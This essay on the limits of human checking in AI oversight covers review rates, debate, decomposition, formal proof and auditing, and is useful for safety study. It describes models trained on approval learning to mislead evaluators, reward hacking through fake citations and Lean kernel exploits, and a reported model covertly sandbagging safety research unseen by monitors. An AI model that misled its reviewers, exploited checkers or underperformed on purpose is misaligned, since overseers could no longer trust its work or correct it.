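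Real users complain about false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, users voted against 283 of its comments. An AI model sorted these by the likely reason for the vote, classing 109 as false positives and another 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so we can't calculate the system's precision from these votes, but people sometimes seem to reject correct criticisms.

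Experts also disagree about which criticisms are right. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct. But because they considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time if they had assigned their verdicts at random in the same proportions. A reviewer who accepted every criticism would also be right most of the time, which makes it hard to tell careful checking from automation bias.

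The benefit of a critic therefore depends on what the person does with its reports. Suppose again that the critic catches 70% of the errors, and that the person accepts 80% of its correct reports. If the person does nothing else, they catch 56% of the errors. If they also read the document independently and find 30% of the errors that the critic missed, the total rises to 65%, about twice what a typical expert catches alone. But if false alarms wear them down until they accept only half of the correct reports, the total falls to 44%, or to 35% if they also stop reading the document themselves.

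## What follows for AI oversight that relies on human checking?

Reviewers miss some kinds of error far more often than others, with or without an AI critic, so checking changes the mix of errors as well as their number.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 answers from an AI model. Of these, 900 are right, 50 contain an obvious error, and 50 contain a subtle one. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones.

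| | Before review | Caught | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Obvious errors | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The review halves the number of errors and reduces the share of answers that are wrong from 10% to 5.3%, but nine in ten of the remaining errors are subtle. Given another 50 errors with this mix, an equally skilled reviewer would catch, on average, 4.5 of the 5 obvious ones and 4.5 of the 45 subtle ones, for a total of 9, or 18%.

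A second reviewer with the same abilities as this one would leave 41 of the 50 remaining errors, and a third would leave 36 or 37. A manager who measures the first reviewer's catch rate at 50% might wrongly expect the second to remove half of the 50.

### Training on approval

Review only removes errors, so it can't increase the number of subtle ones, but training a model on reviewers' approval can. In the example above, reviewers approve a wrong answer 10% of the time if its flaw is obvious and 90% of the time if its flaw is subtle. When the model can't answer a question correctly, training that rewards approval will make subtly wrong answers more common, even if nobody intends this and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

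*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that models have an incentive to fit reviewers' systematic mistakes, and gives sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as an example. If a reviewer approves wrong answers at random, the mistakes mostly add noise, because no particular habit earns the model extra approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this with real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, using an automatic stand-in for human approval as the reward. For the reading questions, the stand-in was a model trained on human judgements. For programming, it was whether the program passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

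Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly got any more answers right. The researchers also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

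| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests.

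In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later identified serious faults in the training. The code had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve mainly by sounding more persuasive. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack information.

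Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran one of the two reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. With the newer model and the short passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice.

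The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, but it reasonably illustrates what can happen when a model can't improve at a task but can still get better at winning approval. This situation could be common in scalable oversight, which is meant for work that is hard to do and hard to judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented citations as a milder case, since they can make an answer look well sourced when it isn't, and finds them in released models that nobody had tried to corrupt.

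### Do people check the AI or defer to it?

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model did alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest that part of this gain probably came from people answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting what the model told them, rather than from catching its mistakes.

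A person can use a model's answers to outscore the model without checking any of its arguments. Suppose the model gets 70% of questions right, and the person is sure of the correct answer to 20% of them, which are as hard for the model as the rest. If the person answers those and copies the model on the others, they score 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

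On the factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they didn't talk to it at all. This fits the simple strategy, but people probably also ask more about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories that people didn't have time to read, so the gain on those questions needs another explanation.

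Recchia's team then ran a larger experiment of their own. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Most of the freelancers had no expertise in these subjects. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

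GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants with the extra guidance got 73% right and the others 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

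People's average confidence in the wrong answers went up after they did research. If the research had been any good at exposing errors, and they had weighed what they found correctly, their confidence should have gone down. They probably gave too much weight to details that fitted the answer, or to the absence of a contradiction. Becoming more confident after finding nothing wrong can be reasonable, just as a clean review is weak evidence that a document is sound.

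These participants were not experts, and an experienced surgeon might have spotted the wrong surgery answers at once. The experiment also tested only a very simple form of help. Recchia and colleagues say that we can learn little from their null results about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that the bias may be weaker with better methods or more knowledgeable judges. The doctors and teachers who left AI errors in place show that expertise doesn't remove the problem, but they faced different tasks.

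In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people and AI do better together across a wider range of tasks, including spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. They collected answers from more than 420 members of the public. On the main test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers based on how confident the model and the raters were was right 69.3% of the time.

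The potential gain was larger than 0.4 points, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the rule had little basis for deciding when to ask a person. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Showing people the AI's two most likely answers didn't solve this, though it raised the human raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI had been right and 5.3 points where it had been wrong, and the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Seeing the answers mostly helped people accept correct suggestions, but oversight requires them to reject incorrect ones. These raters weren't experts either, and the questions came from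 public datasets that the model may have seen in training.

### Asking people to judge a disputed point

If people are bad at finding errors, perhaps they should judge arguments about errors instead. In debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person decides which is right. Pointing out flaws in the other's case helps each system win, so the person doesn't have to search for them. This is plausible because people in the experiments with AI critics found more flaws when an AI pointed to possible ones.

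*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports a smaller experiment with 192 participants. People who read an AI's arguments for both answers did better on questions where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 73%, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the AI. The AI alone got 75%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested real debates in which each side spoke three times in at most 100 words. People without relevant expertise made 507 judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

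| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs and that hearing from one AI doesn't. But judges had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. After a debate, a single judge still picked the false answer 42% of the time. Replacing people with weaker AI judges would be cheaper, but debate didn't help most of these judges as much, and it made some less accurate.

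Rhetoric can also sway a judge, regardless of who is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also be rewarded for using the tricks that work.

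Debate has a harder problem when the honest side knows that an answer is wrong but can't show where. Carlos Simpson was in this position when he disputed Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem, and the dispute stayed unresolved for 15 years. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study in which debate did better than the other oversight methods tested, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

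### Breaking the work into small steps

Another way to make judging easier is to break a long piece of work into parts that a person can check one at a time. This should help reviewers catch errors that they would see if they read the right passage closely. It doesn't help with errors in how the parts combine. For example, someone who checked the two colour swaps in Kempe's proof separately would have approved both, because each is valid on its own and the error is in assuming that both can always be done together.

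Xu's team had GPT-5-mini split the questions on which its confidence was lowest into subtasks, nearly nine per question on average, and sent people the subtasks on which its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was zero on all three sets of deception tasks.

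The test covered only 122 questions across all of these subjects, so the individual figures are very rough. The reason for the failure on deception is more informative. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been acting suspiciously, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. Whoever divides the work decides which errors people have a chance to catch, so if an untrusted AI does it, someone has to check the division too.

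False alarms also accumulate. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, an argument with 50 sound steps has a 64% chance of drawing at least one objection. Someone has to settle each objection, and a team that sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss objections without checking them.

### Formal proof

Formal proof is the fullest form of this approach, and it removes the part of checking that referees find hardest. A person still has to check the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof but can contain subtle errors.

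Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that discards the input and returns an empty list would meet this requirement, and the proof would be valid. The error is in the statement being proved, which should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. With a formal proof, reviewers therefore have less text to check, but they still have to notice what the statement omits.

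Much of what overseers need to judge can't yet take this form. Nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a clinical trial to support its conclusion, or for a safety analysis to have considered the important risks.

The program that checks the proofs can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture for Lean, the most widely used proof checker. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no declared gaps, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check of a proof. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a plainly false statement and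 reported it on 28 July. The developers published a fix an hour later.

Adding a second, independent checker protects well against accidental errors, because a single accident is unlikely to get past both, but it protects less well against someone who studies both checkers and looks for a way past each. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both Lean's bug and a different bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had only recently fixed.

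*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that people who read the Collatz proof could see that it was a cheat, and argues that people still need to be suspicious of formal definitions and statements. In September 2026, the Lean developers fixed three more kernel faults that AI testing had found, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

If developers reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts, training will favour proofs that exploit any remaining bugs the model happens to find, much as training on human approval favours errors that people miss. But developers can fix the checker and recheck every old proof. Human reviewers can't quickly recheck years of work, and documenting a mistake doesn't stop them from repeating it. Formal checking therefore has a large advantage where a statement can be made formal.

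### Measuring reviewers on the job

A company that relies on human checking should test how well its own reviewers catch errors. One way is to recheck a random sample of approved work far more thoroughly. The sample has to be random because auditors who choose what to recheck will pick work that looks suspicious, and subtle errors don't make work look suspicious.

Suppose auditors recheck 300 randomly chosen approved answers and find no errors. If they never miss an error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved answers are wrong. That limit rises to 2% if they catch only half of the errors. Checking more answers won't reveal errors that the auditors can't recognise, so a deep audit needs more time and better methods, such as rerunning an analysis from the raw data.

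The other way is to plant errors in ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that get through. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 100 has a measured detection rate of 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin is about 20 points, so a company can usually measure how well its reviewers do as a group long before it can compare individuals.

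The choice of planted errors matters even more. In the example with 1,000 answers, a test with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors would give a detection rate of 50%, although the rate on the errors that remain is 18%. A better test would reuse errors that earlier reviewers missed and that came to light later. That test would still be somewhat too easy, because it would leave out errors that nobody has found yet.

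*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, if one output in 20 were wrong, fewer than one in five of their objections would be right. The experts changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). A company that recorded only the final ratings would therefore not know how many errors its reviewers had noticed.

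Companies that don't want to write their own test errors can use published ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,400 usable examples of long answers or arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked whether each was sound and, for most of the flawed ones, what was wrong with it. A tester can therefore tell whether a reviewer found the real error or rejected the answer for a bad reason.

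In one of the medical sets, AI models made all the errors, on questions chosen because they were difficult for AI. A single clinician correctly identified the error in 34% of the flawed answers, close to the rates for journal reviewers and for the doctors who edited AI drafts. The best of eight AI models, none newer than May 2025, identified it in 80%. Several clinicians had helped decide the right answers, so a group might have done much better than the one who took the test.

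A group of three clinicians did better on a set of surgery answers, which they judged one sentence at a time. By majority vote, they identified the right error in 85% of the 39 flawed sentences. Because the questions were different and the sample was small, we can't say how much of the improvement came from having more reviewers and how much from judging single sentences. It is still some of the better evidence that breaking up a text helps experts.

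Experts found bad reasoning much harder to catch when it led to a correct conclusion. In one set of faulty arguments about computer code, they named the real problem 60% of the time, but only 26% of the time when the argument had reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts often disagreed about what the problem was, so some of these misses may not be real misses. But an overseer who checks only whether the conclusion looks right would have no reason to look for these errors.

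Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their collection may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. The examples are also public, so developers can't assume a new model hasn't been trained on them. They are more useful for comparing oversight methods than for estimating how many errors a particular company's reviewers miss.

### When partial detection is enough

Reviewers don't always need to catch most errors. If an AI system keeps making the same kind of mistake, catching it once may be enough to prompt an investigation. The table shows the chance of catching at least one error, assuming reviewers catch or miss each one independently.

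| Detection rate | 5 errors | 10 errors | 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 18% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Over 99% |

This is a strong argument for human checking of routine work, even at the detection rates reviewers achieve. But it depends on the errors being independent. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of error, they will miss the twentieth example as easily as the first. Someone also has to investigate the error that reviewers catch instead of just correcting it.

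Catching only some errors can also be enough when people can undo the damage. A company can release new code to a few users and restore the old version if problems appear. Mathematicians often repair published proofs years later without losing the theorem. In both cases, the review is only one of several chances to find the error.

Even a low detection rate can discourage errors if the penalty is large enough. Suppose training gives a model one point when a reviewer approves its answer, nothing when it answers "I don't know", and a penalty when the reviewer catches an error. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, a penalty of more than 2.3 points makes a wrong answer score worse on average than "I don't know". If they catch 10%, the penalty has to be more than 9 points.

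Such penalties are risky if reviewers raise many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a penalty of 9 points, a correct answer would also earn nothing on average, and the model would learn to answer "I don't know". Rechecking every objection before applying the penalty would help if the second check is reliable. Penalties also can't prevent mistakes that the model has no way of detecting.

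The errors may also be deliberate. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. A system that can predict which flaws its overseers tend to miss could produce only those, and the detection rates in the table would then overstate how often reviewers catch its errors.

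Human checking is weakest when a single error matters and nobody can undo it. For example, a company might rely on a safety analysis to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't recall them. If the analysis contains a serious error, a reviewer who catches 30% of such errors has only one chance to find it before release, and a 70% chance of missing it.
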